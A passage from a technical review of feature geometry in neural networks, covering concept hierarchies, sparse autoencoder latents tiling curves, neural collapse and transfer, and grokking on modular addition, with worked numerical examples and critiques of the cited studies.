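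*Intricacies of Feature Geometry*, the critique described earlier, found the same pattern for nonsense categories and untrained vectors. A small example shows why. If a vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Take six such vectors of length 1 and call the first three tokens "bleggs", a made-up category. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The step from this average to the first token is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with the average is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The hierarchy is therefore exactly orthogonal, as it would be for any other grouping of the tokens. Gemma has many more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately there, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* argues that high dimensionality keeps the result close to exact.

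Simplices are even weaker evidence, because any three points that are not on the same line form a triangle, and a handful of points in thousands of dimensions will almost always form a simplex.

A better test is whether the angles follow the hierarchy more closely than they would by chance. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between concepts with distances in WordNet and with cosines for shuffled vectors. This comparison is informative only if the shuffled version keeps smaller categories nested inside larger ones, because "mammal" and "animal" share words, so their vectors overlap however the words are chosen. In the example above, the first token has a cosine of 0.58 with the bleggs and 0 with the other three tokens.

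Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make a prediction that random vectors would fail. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and give each word a value of 1 with itself, a with the other word from its own kingdom and b with the words from the other, where a is greater than b and b is positive. The resulting table has four basic patterns, each with a strength (its eigenvalue):

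| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| All four words alike | 1 + a + 2b |
| Plants against animals | 1 + a − 2b |
| Flower against tree | 1 − a |
| Bird against fish | 1 − a |

Since a is greater than b, the split between plants and animals is stronger than the finer splits, so word vectors built from the strongest patterns will separate broad categories first. Nava and Wyart find this order in word2vec, an older method for producing word vectors, and in Gemma 2B. They conclude that hierarchical geometry is real but needs neither exactly orthogonal directions nor a special mechanism for hierarchies. It can come from which words occur together, as with the circle of months in the toy network trained on text.

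*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that Germanic languages form a simplex under the causal inner product. The simplex alone would be unremarkable, but the paper also finds that more similar languages are closer together, which chance would not produce.

### Regions and groups of directions

A polytope is a region, and some researchers treat regions, rather than directions, as the general case. In 2025, Fel and colleagues described the vectors that image models assign to parts of an image as sums of points from several convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points. If one region had corners for a rabbit and a dog, every point between them would also be a valid value. It can be hard to recover the points from their sum, because different choices of points can give the same total.

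*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a simpler region to each of many concepts, using a cone around the average direction of 50 examples, cut off at their shortest and greatest lengths. On average, 94.3% of new examples fell inside, but a region fitted to an arbitrary collection of inputs would contain about the same share of new examples from that collection. Each of the region's three limits (widest angle, shortest length and greatest length) is set by the most extreme of the 50 examples, so a new example from the same source has a 1 in 51 chance of falling outside it. The expected coverage is therefore roughly 1 − 3/51, or 94.1%.

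The other measure, which is more informative, compares how often the region contains members and non-members of the concept, with 0.5 meaning no separation. For visual concepts, the average was between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on the model and component. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words. The visual scores might be low because a cone is the wrong shape, not because the models fail to separate the concepts.

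Dictionary directions form larger groups too. A team led by Max Tegmark at MIT mapped them at three scales, from local clusters to larger functional groups called lobes to the dictionary as a whole. Latents for mathematics and code form one lobe, and the whole dictionary spreads much further along some axes than others. Latents that are active in the same texts lie closer together than they would in a random arrangement, so the grouping is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come partly from the autoencoder. The experiments with artificial vectors showed that a small dictionary tends to mix features that occur together, which would also pull their latents closer.

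### One curve, many latents

Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each covered a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two were active for most counts. Together they closely reconstructed the curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of covering a curve tiling.

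Suppose a network represents the time of day on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has eight latents, 45° apart, for midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and so on. A vector at an angle θ past one latent is an exact sum of that latent and the next, with activations

sin(45° − θ)/sin 45° and sin θ/sin 45°.

Each latent is active for six hours and peaks in the middle. At 3 a.m., only the 3 a.m. latent is active, with a value of 1. At 4.30 a.m., the 3 a.m. and 6 a.m. latents are both active, each with a value of 0.54.

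Anyone who inspected these latents separately would find eight sparse features, each with a clear meaning, but the network has one continuous quantity in two dimensions. Neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Four latents at right angles could also rebuild the circle exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower with eight, because the sum of the activations, averaged around the circle, is 1.05 instead of 1.27.

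Turning all eight latents by 10° would give an equally good dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason autoencoders with different seeds learn different latents. It could also explain why steering with a single latent sometimes works badly, since adding one latent pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it.

Real dictionaries divide curves among latents less tidily. Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that reconstructions kept improving with many more latents than the curve has dimensions. If a small, fixed group of latents spanned each curve, about as many latents as dimensions would be enough. Many latents covered overlapping stretches of a curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others carried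 information about the decade itself.

This makes groups of latents harder to find. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used, did not separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama. Grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better, and also revealed an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

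### Values between those seen in training

Engels and colleagues propose a limited change to the linear representation hypothesis. In their version, an activation vector is still a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular parts, but some parts have more than one dimension. Someone who defends one-dimensional features could reply that the seven days of the week are seven features whose directions overlap because the words appear in similar texts. Both accounts fit the seven points, and they differ mainly over what lies between those points.

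If a network gives each value its own direction, a value missing from training has no direction. The network should treat it as the nearest familiar value or as a blend of two, and its output should change abruptly somewhere between familiar values. If the values lie on a continuous curve, the new value already has a position on it, and later layers that use position along the curve should handle it correctly.

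Engels and colleagues observed that the vectors for the seven days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them in the data they plotted. When they then gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the vectors moved towards the next day, which would fit a continuous circle of time.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but their controls undermine this interpretation. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a separate early–late direction, outside the circle's plane, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The main direction for clock time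 was at 88° to that plane, about what would be expected by chance.

With prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days and moved inwards as the uncertainty grew, so the gaps between days don't represent uncertainty either. In ordinary web text, the vectors at first seemed to fill the gaps. Most of this scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together, and seven clusters remained after Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift.

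Smooth changes in a model's output are less informative than they look. When Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors gradually between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the output probabilities changed gradually. Gupta and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. Steering close to the output gave smooth changes, but steering at layer 2 gave steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. The model's scores for weekday tokens partly explain this pattern.

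The weekday results favour separate states over a continuous ring, but weekdays suit that view unusually well because nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. Colours and temperatures do have intermediate values, but Gupta and colleagues did not test them. The character count is the best evidence for a useful curve, because ten latents cover 150 counts. However, the training text presumably included all of those counts, even the ones between the latents' peaks. A more direct test would be to train a language model on text with no lines of, for example, 60 to 70 characters, and then give it lines of those lengths.

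Fitting a model's representations more closely to an ideal curve does not necessarily make the model more accurate. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned to place character counts on an idealised helix misjudged line breaks by an average of 7.3 characters, while a model fine-tuned on the task itself misjudged them by 4.6. Yet the second model's counts followed the helix less closely over the full range from 20 to 300 (R² of 0.19, against 0.34 for the first).

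## Image classifiers whose classes shrink to points

In the language models of the previous section, the days of the week formed seven clusters with little between them. Image classifiers can form much tighter clusters. By the end of training, all the training photographs of one class, such as dogs, may produce almost the same activation vector in the last layer before the output, with a different vector for each class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named this pattern neural collapse.

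A fully collapsed layer satisfies all three claims about structure. Inputs cluster, each image activates a single feature (its class), and the class directions are close to perpendicular when there are more than a few classes. If this structure were enough to make a network generalise, the effect should be easy to see in collapsed classifiers.

### Four properties of a collapsed layer

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. They kept training long after the networks could classify almost every training image correctly, and tracked the activation vectors in the last layer. Papers on neural collapse call these vectors "features", but the word has a different meaning in this report.

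Four changes happened together. The vectors for each class moved closer to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, approached equal lengths and an even spread. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's mean. Finally, the network's decisions came to match the rule of choosing the class with the nearest mean.

A simple measure of the shrinking is the ratio of within-class to between-class variance:

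(average squared distance of a vector from its class mean) / (average squared distance of a class mean from the overall mean).

Suppose a layer outputs one number, which averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If each image's output is 0.5 above or below its class mean, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.25. If each is 0.1 away, the ratio is 0.01. Papyan and colleagues use a version of this ratio that compares the two variances direction by direction.

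When the class means are evenly spread, the number of classes determines the angle between them. If K class means have length 1, add up to zero, and have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This must equal zero, so c = −1/(K − 1). Three classes form the triangle from the toy networks, with cosines of −0.5. For ten classes, the cosine is −0.11 and the angle is about 96°.

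Chance alone would produce nearly the same angles in a wide layer. Subtracting the average from ten random vectors in 512 dimensions, the width of a typical ResNet18's last layer, gives pairwise cosines that are usually within about 0.04 of −0.11. The final angles are therefore weak evidence that training has arranged the classes. The fact that the angles became more even during training is more informative, because it shows that the class means did not start out evenly spread.

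Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two properties follow from the first two if the output weights are the best possible for the collapsed vectors. When the class means are symmetric, the best weights for a class point along its mean. The squared distance from a vector h to a class mean μ is ‖h‖² − 2⟨h, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖², and only the middle term differs between classes when the means have equal lengths. The class with the highest score therefore also has the nearest mean.

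### Why training keeps shrinking the classes

Training can still lower the loss of a network that already classifies every training image correctly. With two classes, the usual loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The classification is correct whenever s is above 0, but the loss keeps falling as s grows, from 0.31 at s = 1 to 0.007 at s = 5. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

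The network could lower its loss by making its vectors and weights longer, but weight decay penalises that. If lengths are limited, the same position in the layer gives the lowest loss for every image of a dog, so training pulls all the images of a class towards one point. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the process is gradual and starts before the network reaches zero training error.

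Papyan and colleagues also offer a reason for the even spread. Suppose the class means have length at most 1 and random noise moves each vector away from its mean. When the noise is small, the error rate depends mainly on the distance between the closest pair of means, so the best arrangement makes that distance as large as possible. They prove that only the evenly spread arrangement is optimal. For ten classes, the distance between evenly spread means is 1.49, compared with 1.41 if the means were perpendicular. With 1,000 classes, the difference almost disappears.

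Most theoretical work on collapse uses a simplified model in which training can place each image's activation vector anywhere, and various versions of this model provably collapse. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that the model ignores the images, which suggests that collapse depends only on the labels. In support, the paper cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which collapse occurred even with random labels. Since a network cannot learn to predict random labels on new images, collapse on the training data is not by itself a sign of generalisation.

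### Accuracy on new images

Papyan and colleagues suggest that neural collapse improves generalisation, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes it as a structure that can do so.

In the original experiments, 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset had higher test accuracy at the end of training than when the network first reached almost zero training error. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet and from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet.

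This comparison is biased towards finding a gain. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the run with the best test accuracy in the final epoch, which favours runs that improved late. They also cut the learning rate twice during training, which can raise accuracy on its own. Most importantly, the comparison varies the length of training rather than collapse itself. Resistance to adversarial examples improved over the same period, but longer training could explain that too.

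Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether collapse also happens on new images. They trained similar networks on five image collections until the training loss was close to zero. The variance ratio became very small on most training sets, though not all. On the test sets it stayed much higher and did not become negligible in any setting.

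They also varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Networks trained on more images showed less collapse on the training images by the usual measure, but they grouped test images more tightly and generalised better.

Hui and colleagues caution that they trained for a limited time, and they expect that the training ratio would fall to zero at every size with unlimited training. They also caution that the tighter grouping of test images does not explain the better accuracy, since any network that makes fewer errors must have less scatter in its decisions.

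Collapse on the training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. A network can in principle collapse perfectly on its training images and respond randomly to new ones. Conversely, networks that see each training example at most once have no opportunity to fit the training set exactly, so they do not collapse, yet Hui and colleagues cite experiments in which such networks matched the accuracy of networks trained to fit their data. (The next section describes a test of whether collapse is needed when networks generalise late.)

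### What a collapsed network can transfer

Collapse could cause more trouble when someone reuses the network for another task. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to separate animals from objects, using ten equally common types of image, five in each group. If the network collapsed completely on new images too, it would map every image to one of two points. A classifier built on this layer to identify the ten types could give each point only one label, so it could use at most two of the ten. Each type makes up 10% of the images, so the classifier's accuracy could be at most 20%.

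The argument assumes complete collapse on *new* images, which Hui and colleagues had just shown does not happen. They therefore tested whether collapse on training images does similar harm. They trained one network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and another to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of each network at various points in training, then retrained all the layers of each copy to recognise the individual digits or objects. Copies that had collapsed more ended up less accurate on the new task.

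The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the two-way task, so some other effect of training could be responsible. The digit experiment used only 100 test images, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by several percentage points. Retraining every layer also makes it hard to tell how much information the collapsed layer had lost. Hui and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on the unchanged layer, because it transferred much worse.

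Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse explains why transfer works so well. They measure how tightly two classes are grouped with

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between their means).

They argue that if each class has many training images and V is small on them, V should also be small on new images of the same classes. They then treat the classes as a random sample from a larger population. If the network has trained on enough classes, V should also be small for classes it has never seen. A few labelled examples of each new class are then enough to estimate its mean, and most other images lie closest to the mean of their own class.

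The last step comes with a guarantee. With k new classes and n labelled examples of each, the error rate is at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five examples each and V = 0.01, this gives an error bound of 77%, barely below the 80% error of random guessing. To guarantee an error below 10%, V would have to be about 0.001. Galanti and colleagues derive much stronger guarantees for vectors that are spread symmetrically around their means, but real activation vectors may not be spread this way.

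They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, then tested them on five new classes at a time. During training, V fell on the training images, on new images of the same classes and on the new classes. Networks trained on more classes grouped the images of each new class more tightly and classified them more accurately.

But the networks trained on more classes tended to have larger values of V on their own training classes, so across these networks, weaker collapse on those classes went with better transfer. A simpler explanation is that a network trained on 60 classes has to preserve more differences between images than one trained on five, and some of those differences are useful for new classes.

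Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, identified problems in their own earlier proof. If two possible classes have almost the same mean, V for that pair is very large, and a few such pairs can make the average V useless even when the classifier rarely makes mistakes. The new proof bounds the error rate directly. They no longer claim that collapse itself carries over to new classes, only that weaker forms of clustering do. They describe the new bounds as typically loose and intend them as a proof of concept.

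The results of Hui and colleagues and those of Galanti and colleagues can both hold, even though their conclusions seem to conflict. Hui and colleagues keep the training set fixed, let training run indefinitely, and say collapse has occurred only if the ratio goes to zero. Galanti and colleagues study what happens as the number of images and classes grows, and count a small ratio as success. The scatter of new images can shrink as the training set grows without ever reaching zero for a training set of fixed size.

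The two sets of experiments also test different kinds of transfer. In the superclass experiments, the new task depends on differences within the old classes, such as cat against horse, which training on the original labels encouraged the network to discard. In the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, the new classes are separate categories drawn from the same population as the old ones. Their theory offers no useful guarantee for the superclass experiments, because part of the bound shrinks only as the number of training classes grows, and the superclass networks were trained on only two classes.

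### Structure left inside a collapsed class

A class can keep its internal structure even when the variance ratio is tiny. Suppose one merged class contains airplanes at 10.01 and dogs at 9.99 along some direction, each with a scatter of about 0.001. Another merged class lies around −10. The variance ratio is about one in a million, so the classes look collapsed, but a threshold at 10 still separates airplanes from dogs almost perfectly.

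Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in trained networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the network's features collapsed to five evenly spread points. If the collapse had been complete on new images, accuracy on the original ten classes could not have exceeded 50%, by the same reasoning as the 20% cap.

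They then tried to recover the original ten classes without using their labels. They reduced the activation vectors of the training images to two dimensions, split each merged class into two clusters and trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters. Once they had matched the clusters to the original classes, this classifier was over 93% accurate on the test images, about as good as an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The two groups inside each merged class were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

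Images first grouped by their original class, and the merged classes drew together only later. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. During training, its vectors formed ten clusters, matching the original classes, before separating into 20. The order of events in both experiments suggests that the images shape the layer early in training and the labels shape it later, without erasing the earlier structure.

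This shows that the 20% cap does not describe how real networks behave, but it does not show that collapse is harmless. Airplanes and dogs look very different, so a network might separate them even when nothing in its training requires it. Hui and colleagues merged more similar classes, such as cats and horses, which may be one reason the unchanged layer transferred badly in their experiment. A difference that is a thousandth of the distance between classes may also be hard to learn from a few examples or with a penalty on large weights.

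### Recognising unfamiliar images

Tight clusters could help a network detect that an image belongs to none of its classes. If familiar images all lie close to a few points, there is more empty space where an unfamiliar image might land. But a network with no truck class could still map a truck onto the point for dogs.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the detection of unfamiliar images with transfer in the same networks. They trained a VGG17 on 100 ImageNet classes, measured how collapsed each layer was, and tested the layers on four other image collections. More collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60). They call the second ability "out-of-distribution generalisation", but it counts as transfer here because they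 measured it by training a new classifier on other labels.

These correlations compare layers within a network, and later layers differ from earlier ones in more ways than how much they collapse. A late layer might transfer badly because it is specialised for the original labels in some other way. Hui and colleagues saw in a small network that earlier layers also collapse, but later in training and to a lesser degree.

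Harun and colleagues therefore built a network in two parts, so that one layer could stay varied while another collapsed. The encoder, which does most of the processing, trains with an extra penalty,

−average of log(distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour),

where each vector is first scaled to length 1. The penalty grows without limit as two vectors merge, so it keeps images of the same class apart. The encoder's output then passes through two layers with fixed weights, called the projector, whose weight vectors are spread as evenly as collapsed class means. The complete network classifies images and detects unfamiliar ones, while the encoder alone supplies the vectors for new tasks.

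The table compares this design with ordinary networks, with results averaged over eight other image collections. ViT-T is a small transformer for images. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that a network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, two-part | Detection error, ordinary | Detection error, two-part |
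|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5% | 41.9% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | 49.4% | 47.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | 52.7% | 52.6% | 90.2% | 83.2% |

The two-part networks had error rates 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher on the original 100 classes. Within each network, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder and better at detection, but the encoder was better at transfer. In VGG17, for example, transfer error was 42% with the encoder and 66% with the projector.

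The gains over ordinary networks are less impressive than they look. A score unrelated to familiarity would also accept 95% of unfamiliar images, so the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 detected them no better than chance. Transfer improved clearly only in VGG17 and hardly changed in ViT-T.

Collapse also doesn't explain all the differences. The ordinary VGG17 was more collapsed than the two-part network's encoder (0.77 against 2.18, where lower means more collapsed), but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar images (94.9% error against 87.6%). In ViT-T, detection improved even though the projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network.

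Harun and colleagues made another change that matters at least as much for transfer. They replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from a whole batch of images, with a method that normalises each image separately. When they kept batch normalisation in the two-part VGG17, its transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%. That version's encoder was more collapsed, as their account predicts, but changing the normalisation could affect transfer in other ways.

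### From image classes to words

A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts which token in its vocabulary comes next. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. The vocabulary is larger than the last hidden layer is wide, some tokens are far more common than others, the same text can continue in several ways, and large models are usually trained for only a few passes over their data.

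The vocabulary is too large for the class means to be spread perfectly evenly. K evenly spread class means need K − 1 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the bound from the section on toy networks implies a typical cosine of at least 0.0150 between token directions, only slightly below the 0.0156 typical of random directions. So the small overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured between token directions are not evidence of collapse.

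Ambiguity is a deeper obstacle to full collapse. For example, one opening might always continue with "door", while an equally common one continues with "door" half the time and "window" the other half. To predict both correctly, the model has to give them different activation vectors. Full collapse would require the same vector for both whenever the next token is "door". The model's best prediction for both openings would then be "door" with a probability of 75%, and its average loss would rise from 0.35 to 0.56, even on its training data. A model can still give similar vectors to texts with similar continuations, but that differs from having one point per token.

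Wu and Papyan trained language models of various sizes on simple stories and measured how close they came to collapse. Larger models and longer training brought several of the measures closer to the collapsed pattern, and loss on new text was also lower. Size and training improve a model in many ways, so collapse may not have contributed to the lower loss. Wu and Papyan also report some evidence of a relationship that does not depend on scale, which is more relevant but still a correlation. Changing the degree of collapse while holding size and training fixed would test the connection more directly. Harun and colleagues attempted this for images.

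## Networks that generalise late on modular arithmetic

In image classifiers, collapse and better accuracy tend to appear together with longer training, which makes it hard to tell what depends on what. The stages are further apart on some small tasks, where a network first gets every training example right while doing no better than chance on the rest, then gets the rest right after many times more training. Power, Burda and colleagues first described this behaviour, which they call grokking, in *Grokking* (2022).

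### Memorising a table of sums

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 7 + 8 is 3. Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table of all possible sums with a modulus of 97, then tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. They did the same for other operations.

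Their most extreme example was a network trained on half of a modular division table. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

The delay before generalisation was longer when the networks had less training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, the networks could generalise after training on 25 to 30% of the table. In that range, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%.

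In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, a weight decay of 1, and 40,000 passes through the training data. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes.

Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their extreme run. That run was much longer, and Power and colleagues normally trained their networks on small random batches, which adds noise. They found that such noise helps generalisation, but that weight decay helps more, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most other changes they tried.

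### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. Adding 12 is a full turn, so numbers with the same remainder share a position.

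The network stores each angle as a point on the circle, given by its cosine and sine. The point for 7 is (−0.87, −0.5) and the point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87). Two trigonometric identities combine them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The result is (0, 1), the point at 90°. The network does these multiplications in its attention heads and neurons. The output weights then score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between (0, 1) and the point for c. The score is 1 for the answer 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

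One circle would leave little room for error, because the right answer would score only 0.13 higher than its neighbours with a modulus of 12, and less than 0.002 higher with a modulus of 113. The network therefore uses several circles, and the numbers go round each at a different speed, or frequency. At frequency 5, each number on the clock is 150° further round than the last. The sum of 7 and 8 is again at 90°, and so is 3, but 2 is at 300° and 4 is at 240°, so both now score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The closest rivals are 1 and 5, which score 1 each in total.

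The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's outputs clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The network computes its outputs almost entirely from ten directions in the layer of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

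### Few frequencies, but no isolated points

With a modulus of 113, any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 is a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies, plus a constant. The network's code was very sparse in the sense that its input vectors contained only six of these frequencies at noticeable strength, and its later layers used five.

However, it is not sparse in the sense used for features, where only a few are active for each input. Training selected five frequencies for the whole task, and every number has a position on all five circles, so the same five frequencies are active at full strength for every sum.

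The elements of this code are circles, each described by a cosine and a sine that mean little on their own. There is strong evidence that this network uses its circles to calculate, which is lacking for the circles of days and months in language models.

Even the division into five circles is based on how the network uses them. Because 113 is prime, a position on one circle identifies the number and therefore its position on the other four. The circles are therefore not statistically independent, and the test that Engels and colleagues proposed for separate features would not split them up. But for 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

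This arrangement also differs from neural collapse. On the five circles, pairs with the same sum share a point, as collapse requires, but the points for different sums are not evenly spread. If the circles have equal weight, neighbouring answers have a cosine of about −0.39, whereas an even spread of 113 answers would give every pair −0.009. The neurons also carried information that distinguished pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 5 and 1 + 7. Removing everything from the well-understood neurons except the cosines and sines of the sum lowered the loss by 77%. The network therefore still had some variation within classes, even though it answered almost every unseen sum correctly.

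### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm's development with two measures. The first is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the outputs. The second is the loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed, which stays low as long as the network relies on memorisation.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, its training and test losses barely moved, but removing the key frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was replacing memorised answers with the general method. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the test loss suddenly dropped, and the weights shrank sharply and became much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

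One explanation is weight decay. Memorising needs more weight for each additional example, while the general method needs the same amount however large the table is. Once the network has learned both, dropping the memorised answers reduces the weight-decay penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, credits Varma and others with deriving predictions from this explanation and confirming them. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too small a dataset.

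In this network, sparsity in the frequencies rose most sharply as test performance improved. Both changes could follow from the removal of memorised answers, so the timing does not show that sparsity caused the improvement. Researchers also have to know the final frequencies before they can apply the two measures to earlier stages of training.

### Late generalisation as late collapse

Two papers from September 2025 disagree about the role of collapse in this delay. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) argue that networks generalise late because the vectors within each class draw together late. They rescale the layer so that its longest vector has length 1, then consider the variance within each class over the whole population, meaning all possible inputs and not only the training examples.

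Suppose the average vector for a class lies at a distance m on the correct side of the boundary with another class, and V is the first class's population variance. The chance that an input falls on the wrong side is then at most

1/(1 + m²/V).

A smaller V lowers this limit. With ten classes there are nine boundaries to cross, so guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires distances of more than nine times √V.

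Training can act only on the variance of the training examples, so Sakamoto and Sato also bound the gap between that variance and the population variance. The bound shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. But their main experiment had only about 100 images per class, and at that number the bound is more than 1, even before it accounts for large weights. The variance itself cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that experiment. The lack of a guarantee matters because a network can collapse on its training set without generalising, as happens with random labels.

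The delay comes from a calculation of how long each stage takes. For a learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting the training set takes on the order of

(1/η) log(1/ε₁)

steps, and collapse takes on the order of

(1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂),

where ε₁ and ε₂ set how small the loss and the variance have to become. With a weight decay of 0.01 and equal targets, the second time is about 100 times the first. Both formulas say when a stage will be complete at the latest, so they allow for a long delay but do not prove that there must be one. The proof assumes a squared loss, a smooth activation function, suitable starting weights and a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples.

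Sakamoto and Sato tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network with 200 neurons in each hidden layer on 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times the usual size to delay generalisation. At every level of weight decay, the variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted its training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. But weight decay also affects the size of the weights and much else, so this experiment does not show that the fall in variance caused the rise in accuracy.

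Results were less consistent in other networks. A convolutional network showed no delay, and its within-class variance fell as its accuracy rose. A small image transformer also showed no delay, but its accuracy followed the ratio of within-class to between-class variance rather than the within-class variance itself.

The paper leaves out modular arithmetic on the grounds that its answers are ordered and the task is closer to regression than to classification. This reasoning is debatable because the networks of Power and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues output one of a set of separate symbols, as a classifier does.

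### Training against collapse and against flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained networks on half the modular arithmetic table for a million steps, with a weight decay of 1. They measured neural collapse with the ratio V from Galanti and colleagues, summed over all pairs of classes. This sum began to fall while the networks were still memorising, whereas a measure of flatness changed only around the time they began to generalise.

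A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. The version that Han and colleagues calculate for the last layer is, for each example,

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ p²),

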